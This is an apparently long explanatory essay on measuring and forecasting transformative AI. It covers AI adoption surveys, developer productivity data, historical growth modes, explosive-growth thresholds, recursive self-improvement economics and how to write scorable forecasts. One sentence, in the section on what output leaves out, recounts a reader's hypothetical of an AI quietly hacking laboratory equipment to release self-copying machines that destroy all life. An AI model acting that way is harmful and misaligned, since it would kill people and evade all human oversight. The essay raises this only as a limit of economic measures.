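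Hanson's reply therefore holds for the average organisation but not for the gap between organisations. It also assumes that the capacity to absorb ideas stays roughly the same. If AI could rewrite the hospital's procedures and retrain its staff, the limit of 10 would rise too.

### Figures on adoption and output

Measuring adoption over time requires asking the same question in each survey. In its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, the US Census Bureau asked firms whether they had used AI in producing goods or services during the previous two weeks. In September 2023, 3.7 percent said yes, and by the summer of 2025 about 9 percent did. Late in 2025 the Bureau widened the question to cover any business function, and the share jumped to around 17 percent, largely because of the new wording.

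More than doubling in two years is fast, but 9 percent is much lower than the figures Alexander quoted. This is partly because the survey counts firms, many of them small, and relies on their managers' answers, so it would miss a doctor who consults ChatGPT without telling anyone.

Adoption also doesn't show how much more people produce. Software is a good test because programmers adopted AI early and their work leaves a record at every step. Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026). They compared each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active one in the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work on their own.

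| Measure | Output as a multiple of output without the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 |

The developers wrote about 17 times as much code but released only 30 percent more software. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human work between writing and releasing, such as reviewing changes. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for human effort.

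A simple version of their model shows how strong this effect is. Let *C* be the amount of code and *H* the amount of human effort, both starting at 1, and give them equal weight (an assumption made here for illustration):

output = (½*C*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.25. If *C* rises to 2.8 and *H* stays at 1, output rises by 24 percent. Even if *C* becomes infinite, output rises by only 26 percent. To double output, the firm would have to increase human effort as well, or find a way for AI to do some of it.

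The researchers also looked at four marketplaces for apps and browser extensions. New apps had become more common overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. The new apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them; the data don't show which.

These results support Narayanan and Kapoor's picture of separate stages with separate speeds, at least so far. They are observational, although the researchers ran several checks, including the same analysis on coding tools without AI. They also leave out software that companies write for their own use, which could account for a large part of the benefit. Eastwood points out in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for the most independent agents, because those agents can't release software themselves.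 People set that restriction and could change it.

### What would change the grade

Evidence for the lowest level would be that people can't easily go back to doing without the technology. If the price of AI coding tools tripled and firms dropped them without much trouble, that would show the change in programming was reversible, and even the cautious grader would have rated it too high.

For AI to count as transformative rather than narrowly transformative, productivity would have to rise for several years in industries that have little in common, such as farming, insurance and hospitals. Reorganisation might be an earlier sign. A hospital that redesigns its wards and its doctors' jobs around AI is stronger evidence than one that buys 5,000 licences, just as a factory that changed its layout to suit electric motors was stronger evidence than one that only bought them. Trials in which professionals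 do realistic work with and without AI would also help, because they measure usefulness directly.

Exam-style tests of AI would help much less. Both camps in the joint statement expected AI to match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor think such scores reveal little about whether AI can do a job. AI 2027 gives more weight to some benchmarks, mainly those that test how well AI can do AI research.

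The highest level requires changes in measures like life expectancy, energy use and income per person as large as those that followed the Industrial Revolution. Economists have also proposed thresholds for growth. All of these signs could appear decades after the impact is locked in, so Karnofsky's wage test is more useful as a warning. To apply it, researchers could draw 1,000 tasks at random from the jobs of 2016, with the chance of selection proportional to pay, and have AI attempt them all. If the AI could do more than half without help, for about what a person would charge, it would probably pass.

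If the last rows of the table caught up with the first, with software releases growing as fast as commits and people using the new programs, it would show that AI had started to do the reviewing, testing and polishing that now slow programmers down. Narayanan and Kapoor could attribute this to software being an unusual industry, but that would be much harder if hospitals and law firms saw the same change within a couple of years.

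## Economic growth as the measure

Measuring a technology's impact by the rate of economic growth takes much less judgement than comparing it with electricity or the Industrial Revolution. The growth rate is a number that economic historians have estimated going back thousands of years, and it doesn't depend on how strange people find the new world.

The usual quantity is *gross world product*, the market value of everything the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. If it grows by a fraction *g* each year, then

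doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*)

Output doubles in about 23 years at 3 percent annual growth and in about 2.6 years at 30 percent. Over 70 years, it would grow eightfold at the lower rate and about 95-million-fold at the higher one, so growth that fast would probably have to stop well within a lifetime.

### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson finished a first version of his history of growth on 11 September 1998, while the argument over Vinge's idea continued. There are no national accounts from 5000 BC, so he relied on figures that the economic historian Brad De Long had worked out from population. When nearly everyone lives close to subsistence, extra output mostly supports extra people, so population is a fair guide to production. The series has 54 data points covering two million years.

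*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) fits these points with a few exponential processes, or *modes*, that take over from one another. The table gives the version Hanson preferred in his May 2000 revision.

| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

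Each growth mode is more than a hundred times faster than the one before. One explanation Hanson considered is that a faster mode can't start until the economy reaches a certain size or density. If the next mode speeds up growth by as much as earlier ones did, output will double every one to two and a half weeks.

That figure depends heavily on the choice of curve. When Hanson added exponentials together, he needed four of them and estimated the next doubling time at between 18 days and four years. His June 1998 post, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, had given a range of one month to four years. Each estimate used much the same history. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, who had also built a statistical model of long-run growth, wrote that the data are "so bad" that fancy mathematics may add little to a verbal argument.

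Part of the preferred version can now be checked against actual growth. In 2000 the world economy was doubling roughly every 15 years, and Hanson explained the gap between that and the 6.3 years of the industrial mode by saying that the world was in the middle of a slow transition to it. By his figures, output should have doubled by about 2013, but according to Open Philanthropy it took until 2019. The acceleration to a 6.3-year doubling time therefore hadn't arrived by then, and the estimate of one to two and a half weeks is calculated from that figure.

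### Thirty percent a year

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) provides the common threshold for a break with ordinary growth. It defines *explosive growth* as growth in gross world product of more than 30 percent a year, about ten times today's rate. World growth first passed 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BC, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900, so tenfold increases have happened before.

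Annual growth in world output has never been anywhere near 30 percent, so the Industrial Revolution would fail Davidson's test, even though the most cited definition of transformative AI uses that revolution as its model. A better way to compare the Industrial Revolution with transformative AI is by how many times faster growth became, rather than by the rate it reached.

Davidson's main argument is that AI could restart a feedback loop that drove economic growth for most of history. More ideas led to more output, which fed more people, who had more ideas. The loop broke around 1880, when richer families began having fewer children, and since about 1900 income per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate of about 2 percent a year. If AI systems could replace people in both production and research, extra output could pay for more AI systems, which would in turn produce more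 ideas.

He concluded that explosive growth by 2100 was plausible but far from certain. He also considered stagnation plausible, because ideas are getting harder to find and population growth is slowing. In a survey he cites, every expert gave a 90 percent chance that average growth per person up to 2100 would be below 5 percent a year. The organisers had shown them only twentieth-century growth rates, which may have made steady growth seem more certain than it is.

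World output is a better measure than one country's output, which can jump when companies move assets across borders. Ireland's statisticians reported growth of 26 percent for 2015, largely because multinational companies had moved assets such as patents there. Life in Ireland changed very little, and world output didn't jump, since the assets already existed elsewhere.

### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus used "Singularity" for a boundary after which computing and AI make economic growth accelerate sharply, and he looked for signs that would appear beforehand. He thought the key question was how well information can substitute for other inputs, such as labour.

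If information and labour are poor substitutes, as AI code and human effort seem to be in software, extra information soon adds little to output. But output can keep rising without limit as information grows if the two are good substitutes. For example, in an economy that uses equal parts of the two, with an elasticity of substitution of 2, making information 100 times as plentiful raises output about thirtyfold.

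A forum summary of his paper, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, lists six tests.

| Indicator | What should happen near a Singularity | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | Accelerates | Slowing |
| Capital's share of income | Approaches 100 percent | Rising slowly |
| Price of capital goods | Falls very fast | Falling slowly, apart from computers |
| Capital stock relative to output | Rises ever faster | Not rising |
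| Information's share of the capital stock | Becomes dominant | Rising slowly |
| Wage growth | Accelerates | Slowing |

Wages can grow fast even when nearly all income goes to the owners of capital. If output rises tenfold while labour's share falls from 60 to 12 percent, workers' total pay still doubles.

Only the two shares were moving much in the direction a Singularity would require, and at their pace they needed a century or more. Nordhaus concluded that the Singularity was not near. However, his data predate today's language models, and the result for the two shares assumes that they keep rising at the same speed, which people who expect a Singularity think will change. The tests are decent evidence that no takeoff was under way in the mid-2010s, but much weaker evidence about the decades after.

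### A higher level or a faster rate

Vinge expected smarter minds to bring ever faster progress. In the 1998 discussion, Hanson objected that being smarter, or running on a faster clock, makes certain kinds of work cheaper, which raises output once. If a new kind of mind doubled everyone's productivity overnight in an economy that produces 100 and grows at 3 percent, the economy would produce 200, then 206, then about 212. It would stay twice as large as it would otherwise have been, but it would still grow at 3 percent.

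Growth would be over 100 percent in the year of the doubling, well above Davidson's threshold. If the same gain took ten years to spread, growth would rise to about 10 percent and then fall back. Anyone using a threshold therefore has to say how long growth must stay above it.

Hanson gave several examples of gains that didn't build on themselves. Computers had been making engineers "smarter" for decades without speeding up Moore's law, because their design tasks got harder too. Schools teach the most valuable ideas first, so each further year of study eventually adds less. Average IQ scores had risen for a century, but at a steady pace. Hanson's own growth modes pointed to a much faster economy within a hundred years, but he thought greater intelligence was a bad reason to expect one.

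### When gains feed back into research

Researchers' productivity would also double, so they would find the next improvement sooner, and that improvement might help them find another. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) worked out the conditions under which this loop can sustain itself.

They start from *algorithmic efficiency*, which is higher the less computing it takes to train an AI system of a given ability. They then ask how a 1 percent rise in efficiency changes the speed at which further improvements arrive. (An *elasticity* is a percentage change in one thing caused by a 1 percent change in another.) In their baseline model, efficiency affects that speed in two ways:

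total elasticity = *a* + *b* × *c*

Here *a* is the direct effect of past improvements on the search for new ones, *b* is the effect of AI capability on research, and *c* is the effect of efficiency on capability. If the total is above 1, the growth rate of efficiency keeps rising even without extra researchers or chips. If it is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant. If it is below 1, growth fades unless people keep adding researchers or chips.

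With made-up values of 0.4 for *a*, 0.5 for *b* and 0.8 for *c*, the total is 0.8, and the growth rate drops by about 13 percent every time efficiency doubles. If AI becomes more useful in research and *b* rises to 0.9, the total is 1.12, and each doubling raises the growth rate by about 9 percent. AI helps with research in both cases, and growth can slow even when research is fully automated if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough. Economists have found that the direct effect alone is well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors.

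Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate for AI using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They assumed that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both been growing threefold a year, so that a proportional increase in research effort produces an equal proportional increase in efficiency. An efficiency gain of about 2.7 times corresponds to 6.5 more points on the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 6.5 points must multiply research effort by 2.7, an increase of roughly 15 percent per point.

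The actual return seems to have been lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic's engineers have since reported working four times as fast with AI, which works out to a gain of 9 percent per point, compounded over the 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and faster engineering raises total research effort by less than it raises engineering.

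But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise in the return. If the first eight points had brought no benefit and the last eight had brought all of it, the return would now be 19 percent per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the return is probably increasing.

The threshold itself could also be wrong. The paper lists estimates of algorithmic progress that run up to tenfold a year. If algorithms improve tenfold a year rather than threefold, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, and the 9 percent return exceeds it. On the other hand, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are now growing ninefold a year while algorithms still improve threefold, the threshold doubles to about 31 percent. So the calculation shows which numbers matter, but we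 can't use it to say with much confidence whether AI research is above or below the threshold. *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), a note by two of the paper's authors for METR, the AI-testing organisation where they work, calls the calculation "very loose" and says that a long and rapid acceleration can't be ruled out.

A modern version of Hanson's point about easy wins is the claim that AI agents have so far taken only low-hanging fruit. In response to such claims, *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. An acceleration could also stop because AI improves only some of the steps in training a model, and the remaining steps then limit overall progress. That would be a one-time gain of the kind Hanson described, though it might look like an explosion for a year or two.

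### What output leaves out

Even a self-sustaining loop might not noticeably raise world output for some time. AI could become very good at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as speeding up code or proving theorems, and improve much more slowly at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues think this kind of narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

Official statistics also miss some of what people gain. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, note that OpenAI had about 15.5 million standard subscribers and an estimated 400 million weekly users, so about 4 percent of users paid. National accounts don't record household use of the free version as consumption. They can also miss improvements in quality. If a hospital's diagnoses improve at the same cost, a statistician who measures its output by its costs will find no change.

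Measured output can even fall as people become better off. Someone who would have paid a lawyer £300 to write a letter gets an equally good one from a free chatbot. Recorded output falls by £300, although the client has the letter and keeps the money. Output recovers once the client spends the £300 on something else, which is why Coyle and Poquiz treat the fall as mainly a short-run effect.

These measurement gaps matter more for judging ordinary progress than for detecting explosive growth. Statisticians would record true growth of 30 percent as 3 percent only if they missed improvements worth about 26 percent of output every year.

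A bigger problem is that a change can be enormous without adding to output. A nuclear war would transform the world and shrink the economy. One reader of *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, a LessWrong post about Davidson's report, imagined an AI that quietly hacks laboratory equipment and releases self-copying machines that destroy all life, with no economic boom beforehand. Power can also shift without much growth. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a small technical lead could become a huge gap in capability between one company or government and all the others. If a government with that advantage took control of its neighbours and left their factories running, world output might hardly change.

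Coyle and Poquiz write that economic statistics show a transformation "only with long lags", because statisticians have to update their categories before they can count new activities. If steam-age Britain had kept tables of what each industry bought and sold, the tables would have shown more steam engines and more cotton, but not the move from cottages to factories. Growth figures would arrive sooner than new categories, but one year of fast growth could be a recovery from a recession. By the time three years of growth at 30 percent had convinced everyone that a transformation was under way, the economy would be 2.2 times its original size.

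### Rebuilding America in a week

According to *Nanotechnology's spring* (Works in Progress, 2022), J. Storrs Hall, an engineer who has written two books on the subject, and his friend Robert Freitas independently estimated that mature molecular nanotechnology could take a week to copy the entire capital stock of the United States: every building, road, bridge, aircraft and ship. That stock is worth about $80 trillion, so 52 copies a year would be worth about $4 quadrillion, or 160 times American GDP.

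The magazine ignores compounding, in which the new factories would build more factories. This is sensible, since a capital stock that doubled every week would grow by an impossible factor of about 4.5 quadrillion in a year.

The calculation also values every copy at today's prices, even though there is no need for 52 copies of the Brooklyn Bridge. According to the same article, nanotechnology would also push the price of products such as computer chips down towards the cost of raw materials. If prices fell by 99 percent, the year's production would be worth about $40 trillion, or 1.6 times GDP, and if they fell by 99.9 percent, it would be worth less than a fifth of GDP.

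Adjusting for inflation doesn't fully solve this, because measured growth still depends on which period's prices are used. In a simple economy, people make 100 goods and provide 100 services, such as haircuts, at £1 each. Nanotechnology then raises the number of goods to 16,000 and cuts their price to 1p, while the number and price of haircuts stay the same. At the old prices, output has risen from £200 to £16,100, or about 80-fold. At the new prices, it has risen from £101 to £260, or about 2.6-fold. American statisticians use the geometric mean of the two, which would give about 14-fold. The methods nearly agree when price changes are small, so growth is a fairly neutral measure in ordinary times, but it is much less neutral during the large changes it is supposed to detect.

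Hall and Freitas estimated what the machines could do, not what an economy would do with them. As Bostrom pointed out, somebody still has to design new products, and agreeing on where to put a building may take years even in a country that can copy all of its buildings in a week. Works in Progress doubts that anyone would rebuild America to the same specifications, and warns that the machines may run into hidden limits. For comparison, birds proved that heavy things can fly, but aeroplanes work on different principles, and machines that flap their wings have never been as good.

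Even if the whole 160-fold rise happened, it would be a change in level, and the growth rate would depend on how long the rise took. Growth would be about 66 percent a year over 10 years, 29 percent over 20, and 11 percent over 50. The same technology, with the same final effect, would count as explosive if the rise took 10 years but would just miss the threshold if it took 20.

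## What a dated forecast has to specify

A forecaster can at least put a date on the arrival of 30 percent annual growth. In September 1998, Hanson tried to find out whether forecasters could also date Vinge's Singularity.

In the post *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, Hanson granted that superhuman AI might well appear if our descendants kept improving their technology for another billion years, and that we would find their world hard to picture. He thought most thoughtful people would agree. The essential difference between this view and Vinge's, Hanson wrote, was "one of timing". Vinge's claim was radical because he expected superhuman AI within a few decades and a transformed world within a few years of that.

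Hanson then asked what exactly Vinge was claiming. As best he could tell, Vinge meant that progress speeds up when processors do. He objected that progress had sped up greatly over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran no faster, and that computers had become far faster over the last century without much effect on the rate of progress. Finney answered that computers might matter only once their total power rivalled that of human brains. Hanson replied that even this might give a doubling time of two years, and he wasn't sure that was fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

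Vinge's two-point summary of 16 September gave neither a date nor a speed, though only he could say how fast was fast enough. Hanson wrote "O.K. Uncle" to the Extropians email list and complained that Vinge kept his dramatic opinions about timing outside his concept and would not defend them. Hanson thought Drexler was in a similar position because he held dramatic private opinions about when nanotechnology would come but, as far as Hanson knew, had not defended them in public.

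Vinge's concept didn't need a date, just as the concept of an earthquake doesn't. But a city deciding how soon to reinforce its bridges also needs an estimate of when an earthquake is likely.

### The parts of a forecast

Vinge would have needed to specify five things to turn his concept into a forecast that someone could score. The right-hand column is invented for illustration.

| Part | What Vinge gave | A version that someone could score |
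|---|---|---|
| Event | Superhuman intelligence | An AI system that outperforms the best human teams at AI research |
| Threshold | None | It wins at least 8 of 10 blind comparisons |
| Observer or data source | None | Five named judges from outside the company |
| Conditions | Technical progress continues | No world war, and no ban on training large models |
| Probability for each date | Surprise if before 2005 or after 2030 | 10 percent by 2030, 50 percent by 2045, 80 percent by 2100 |

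A dated forecast has to state its conditions, because they can change the probability a good deal. Suppose a forecaster gives a technology a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2045 if it isn't banned and a 10 percent chance if it is, and thinks a ban has a 20 percent chance. The overall probability is then 42 percent, so someone who hears only "50 percent" will plan for the wrong number. If a condition isn't written down, the forecaster can also use it later to excuse a wrong forecast.

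Yudkowsky stated the conditions for his forecast in the 1998 discussion. With as much computing power as a human brain and the help of a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he thought he could have a machine with better-than-human scientific abilities running within five years, and that the Singularity would follow between an hour and a year later. With substantially less computing power, he thought he would need about ten years. He never had the help of such a project, so we can't score the forecast.

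### "Powerful AI" by early 2027

A reader can try to supply the missing parts afterwards. In November 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, who works at an AI safety organisation, did this in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of what human minds can do.)

In March 2025 Anthropic had written that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Such systems would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had described millions of copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". That is vivid, but no one can check whether a machine is a genius, so Greenblatt asked what work such a country could take over. He inferred that powerful AI could do all of the following, though a shortage of computing power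 might stop it from doing everything at once:

- run AI research with little or no human help, about as fast as people would or faster
- do nearly all the remote research work of any one company or laboratory, in most scientific fields
- do the vast majority of white-collar work that people can do remotely

He read "early 2027" as the first third of the year and added two months to be charitable. If AI systems obviously can't do any of the three by the start of July 2027, the prediction has failed. He expected AI company employees to be able to judge the first test fairly easily, but thought outsiders might have to wait if a company didn't release its best model.

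The test for failure is clearer than the test for success. If an AI system could run AI research but not do most office work, people could dispute whether the forecast had come true, although Greenblatt treats AI research as the minimum.

Greenblatt also had to work out how likely Anthropic thought this was. "We expect" suggests more than 50 percent. But Anthropic told the US government in a formal submission that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", and Amodei wrote in his original essay only that it could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer. Greenblatt settled on about 50 percent as Anthropic's estimate. His own was about 6 percent, mainly because the prediction required much faster progress than recent trends implied.

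If powerful AI hasn't arrived by July 2027, that will be mild evidence against Anthropic's way of forecasting, because non-arrival is only 1.9 times as likely under Greenblatt's 6 percent forecast as under Anthropic's 50 percent forecast (94 divided by 50). Arrival by then would be much stronger evidence against Greenblatt, because it is about eight times as likely under Anthropic's forecast as under his.

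Greenblatt didn't want to wait until 2027, so he worked out what Anthropic should expect to see before then. He compressed 27 months of the AI 2027 scenario into 17, so that powerful AI arrived in March 2027. The last row of the table gives his own forecast for comparison.

| Date | Research engineers work faster by a factor of | Engineering tasks that AI usually completes would take a person |
|---|---|---|
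| March 2026 | 1.8 | a day |
| June 2026 | almost 3 | two weeks |
| September 2026 | about 5 | many months |
| December 2026 (Greenblatt's forecast) | 1.75 | nearly a day |

These checkpoints are specific, but they leave open who should measure the speed-up. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) cites an April survey of Anthropic staff, whose average answer was a fourfold speed-up, and Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7, for a slightly different measure that covers all labour in AI research. Anthropic was ahead of the schedule for June according to the survey, but had not quite reached the figure for March according to Greenblatt's estimate. Judging by the title of a later post listed in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Greenblatt doubts the survey and would radically shorten his timelines if the fourfold gain were real.

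In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), however, he raised his probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15 percent to just under 30, because AI systems had done much better than he expected on huge programming jobs where a computer can check the result. This is a different event with a later deadline, so it doesn't replace the 6 percent. He adds that his forecasts mostly leave out aggressive government action to slow AI down, a condition readers could easily miss.

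Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark confirmed in September 2025 that the company still held something like its original view. But a commenter on the LessWrong copy of Greenblatt's first post guessed that the view had become a "slightly stale" company line that nobody had officially withdrawn.

### How wording moves the date

Metaculus is a website that collects forecasts from the public and combines them. It asks when someone will announce the first "weakly general" AI system, and separately when someone will announce the first "general" one. The weaker system has to pass four tests:

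- a Turing test (convincing judges in conversation that it is human) of the kind used for the Loebner Prize
- a set of common-sense puzzles about what a pronoun refers to
- the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, at about the level of the top quarter of students
- the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, after less than 100 hours of play

In Manifold's copy of the question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, the general system must get through a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to catch it out. It must also answer expert questions in dozens of subjects, solve programming problems and assemble a complicated model car. A single system must do all of this and be able to explain what it is doing.

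The table shows the median forecasts. Those for 2025 come from Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* and *When will the first general AI system be devised* (both 2020), and the others come from its lists of questions in June 2026 and autumn 2026.

| Date of reading | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| 22 February 2025 | – | 4 April 2030 |
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | – |
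| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 |
| Autumn 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

In the latest reading the two medians are more than three years apart, although a newspaper could call either one "the date of AGI". The stronger test's model car task may account for part of the gap. A system that did all the world's office work but couldn't handle physical objects would fail that test, so anyone using its median to plan for office automation is partly relying on a forecast about robots.

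The medians move over time because people change their minds, not because the questions' wording changes. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported in 2023 that the median for general AI had moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 within a year.

A list of tests also pushes the date back, because the event happens only when a system passes the last one. If each of four tests has an 80 percent chance of being passed by a given date, and they are independent, the chance that all four have been passed is 41 percent. Real tests aren't independent, since one better model may pass several, so the true figure would lie between 41 and 80 percent. The last test to be passed may also be the least interesting. In Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a play-money betting market, one trader bet on "no" because of the video game *Montezuma's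 Revenge* and the requirement for a single system.

That market left the final decision to "industry experts", and another trader refused to bet because they considered such experts biased. Metaculus's list avoids some of this trouble but can go out of date. The Loebner Prize, for example, has not run since 2019, so somebody will have to decide what its judges would have accepted.

Small differences in the rules for resolving a question can affect a forecast more than the forecaster's knowledge of the subject. A reader of Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, considered a question about whether an AI-created song would reach the charts before 2027. He wasn't sure whether it covered songs that people wrote and AI sang, or songs that people built from AI-generated loops, and his estimates ranged from 5 to 80 percent depending on the answer.

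### Two scores on one day

A forecast of a test score has to specify which score counts, because the same model can have more than one. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar computer games in which the player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal. Human testers can solve all of them. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September 2026 by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reported best scores of 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent for OpenAI's newest model.

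The difference came from the *harness*, the software that shows the model each game and passes on its moves. The standard harness is the same for every company's models, and it let Astra carry forward only the notes it wrote down. The other harness used features that OpenAI had designed for its own models. It kept Astra's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condensed long conversations to fit in the model's working memory.

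The harness mattered more than the model's reasoning effort. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7 percent using OpenAI's features, even with its reasoning effort set to "none". That was well above its best result on the standard harness. The same article admits that the outlet had earlier compared Astra's 99.9 percent with an older model's 7.8 percent without mentioning that the scores came from different harnesses.

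Both of Astra's scores are correct. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare companies and the other harness to see what a model can do with tools built for it. But a prediction of "90 percent on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026" would have come true on only one of them so far.

A spending limit would also have affected which results counted. Every run on the standard harness cost more than $26,000 and every run on the other cost less than $24,000, so a $25,000 limit would have excluded the 62.7 percent result and allowed the 99.9 percent one. A forecaster needs to specify the harness, the budget and the set of games, or at least say who will choose them.

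An exact score also doesn't establish whether the event it is meant to indicate has happened. ARC Prize said it was not claiming Astra was AGI. Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived, and the AI critic Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*.

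### "No earlier than"

Some forecasters give only an earliest or a latest date. On 1 January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a long list of predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. In his first review, Brooks (2019) explained that "NET 2028" means no earlier than 2028, "BY 2028" means by that year, and "NIML" means not in his lifetime, which he took to end in 2050. Some predictions have both a NET and a BY date, which gives a window for the event.

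A "no earlier than" (NET) date is hard to get wrong. "NET 2028" fails only if the event happens before 2028, so it counts as correct even if the event happens decades later or never. Brooks originally gave NET 2032 for people on Mars using cargo sent ahead of them, and NET 2036 for a permanent colony. He now thinks these dates were "wildly optimistic", but he still expects to mark both "not wrong" when the years arrive.

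NET dates can still be useful for answering people who promise something sooner. When Brooks wrote that cargo for a Mars crew would land no earlier than 2026, SpaceX was saying 2022. Some readers were very offended when he said electric cars would not reach 30 percent of American car sales before 2027. In 2025 the electric share was below 8.5 percent.

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that his predictions had "held up pretty well" overall and that he had been a little too optimistic. Later that year, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) settled seven more dates early because he saw no chance of a surprise in the time left. Six were NET dates, which he counted as correct. The seventh was a prediction that space-tourism companies would be making short flights more than once a week by 2026, and it failed after both companies in the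 business stopped flying. We would expect this pattern if most technologies arrive late, so it is weak evidence about whether Brooks can distinguish a technology that will arrive in 2030 from one that will arrive in 2045.

Brooks has also had to interpret his own wording. In 2019 "driverless" meant that nobody was operating the car, even remotely. Waymo's robot taxis can ask remote staff for help, so they aren't driverless by that standard. Brooks predicted that driverless taxi services would not reach 50 big American cities before 2028. He now counts Waymo's cars for that prediction, which makes it easier to refute, and he still expects to be right. But he also predicted that no driverless taxi service in a major city would let riders freely choose their pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Waymo already comes close to that in San Francisco, so he might have to mark this prediction wrong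 if he relaxed the definition for it too. An outside judge would have to use one definition for both predictions.

### Narrow and wide forecasts

A precise forecast isn't necessarily an accurate one. "March 2029" is more precise than "some time between 2027 and 2040", but it's also more likely to be wrong. The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures how far a forecaster's probabilities were from what happened:

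Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is a perfect score, 1 is the worst possible, and someone who always says 50 percent gets 0.25.

To score a date, we can ask the same question about every year: will it have happened by the end of this one? Two forecasters both have a median in 2029 for the same invention, and give these probabilities in percent:

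| Happened by the end of | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 | 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow forecast | 0 | 5 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Wide forecast | 20 | 35 | 55 | 70 | 80 | 90 |

Their average scores over the six years depend on when the invention arrives.

| Arrival | Narrow forecast | Wide forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 0.001 | 0.084 |
| 2031 | 0.318 | 0.168 |
| After 2032 | 0.651 | 0.401 |

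The narrow forecaster does almost perfectly if the invention arrives in 2029, and about twice as badly as the wide forecaster if it is two years late. If those were the only two possibilities, the narrow forecast would do better on average as long as the chance of arrival in 2029 was more than 64 percent. So a somewhat overconfident forecaster can still beat an overly cautious one.

Exaggerating confidence worsens a forecaster's expected score, though. Someone who believes an event has a 70 percent chance can expect a score of 0.21 by reporting 70 percent and 0.30 by reporting 100 percent.

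A forecaster's score on a single question is mostly luck. If many events each have a 70 percent chance, a forecaster who always says 70 can expect a score of 0.21, and one who always says 60 can expect a slightly worse 0.22. That gap would be twice its typical random error only after about 340 independent questions. The Singularity is only one question, so a forecaster needs a record on smaller ones, such as Greenblatt's checkpoints, to earn trust. Comparing forecasters fairly also requires scores from the same questions. The studies listed in *AI forecasting in 2026* report scores of about 0.1 for crowds, expert forecasters and language models, but the same forecasters would score better on easier questions.

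### Dating a gradual change

All of this assumes there is an event to date, and a gradual change may not have one. In the 1998 discussion, Sullivan said the Singularity had already happened, Lorrey thought it would always be in the future, and Vinge accepted that it might happen without anyone recognising it.

A gradual change has no single date, but a forecaster can still date when it crosses a given threshold. Humanity urbanized gradually, for example, and the United Nations estimates that the share of people living in towns and cities passed half in 2007. The choice of threshold is partly arbitrary, so a forecaster can date several, such as 10, 50 and 90 percent.

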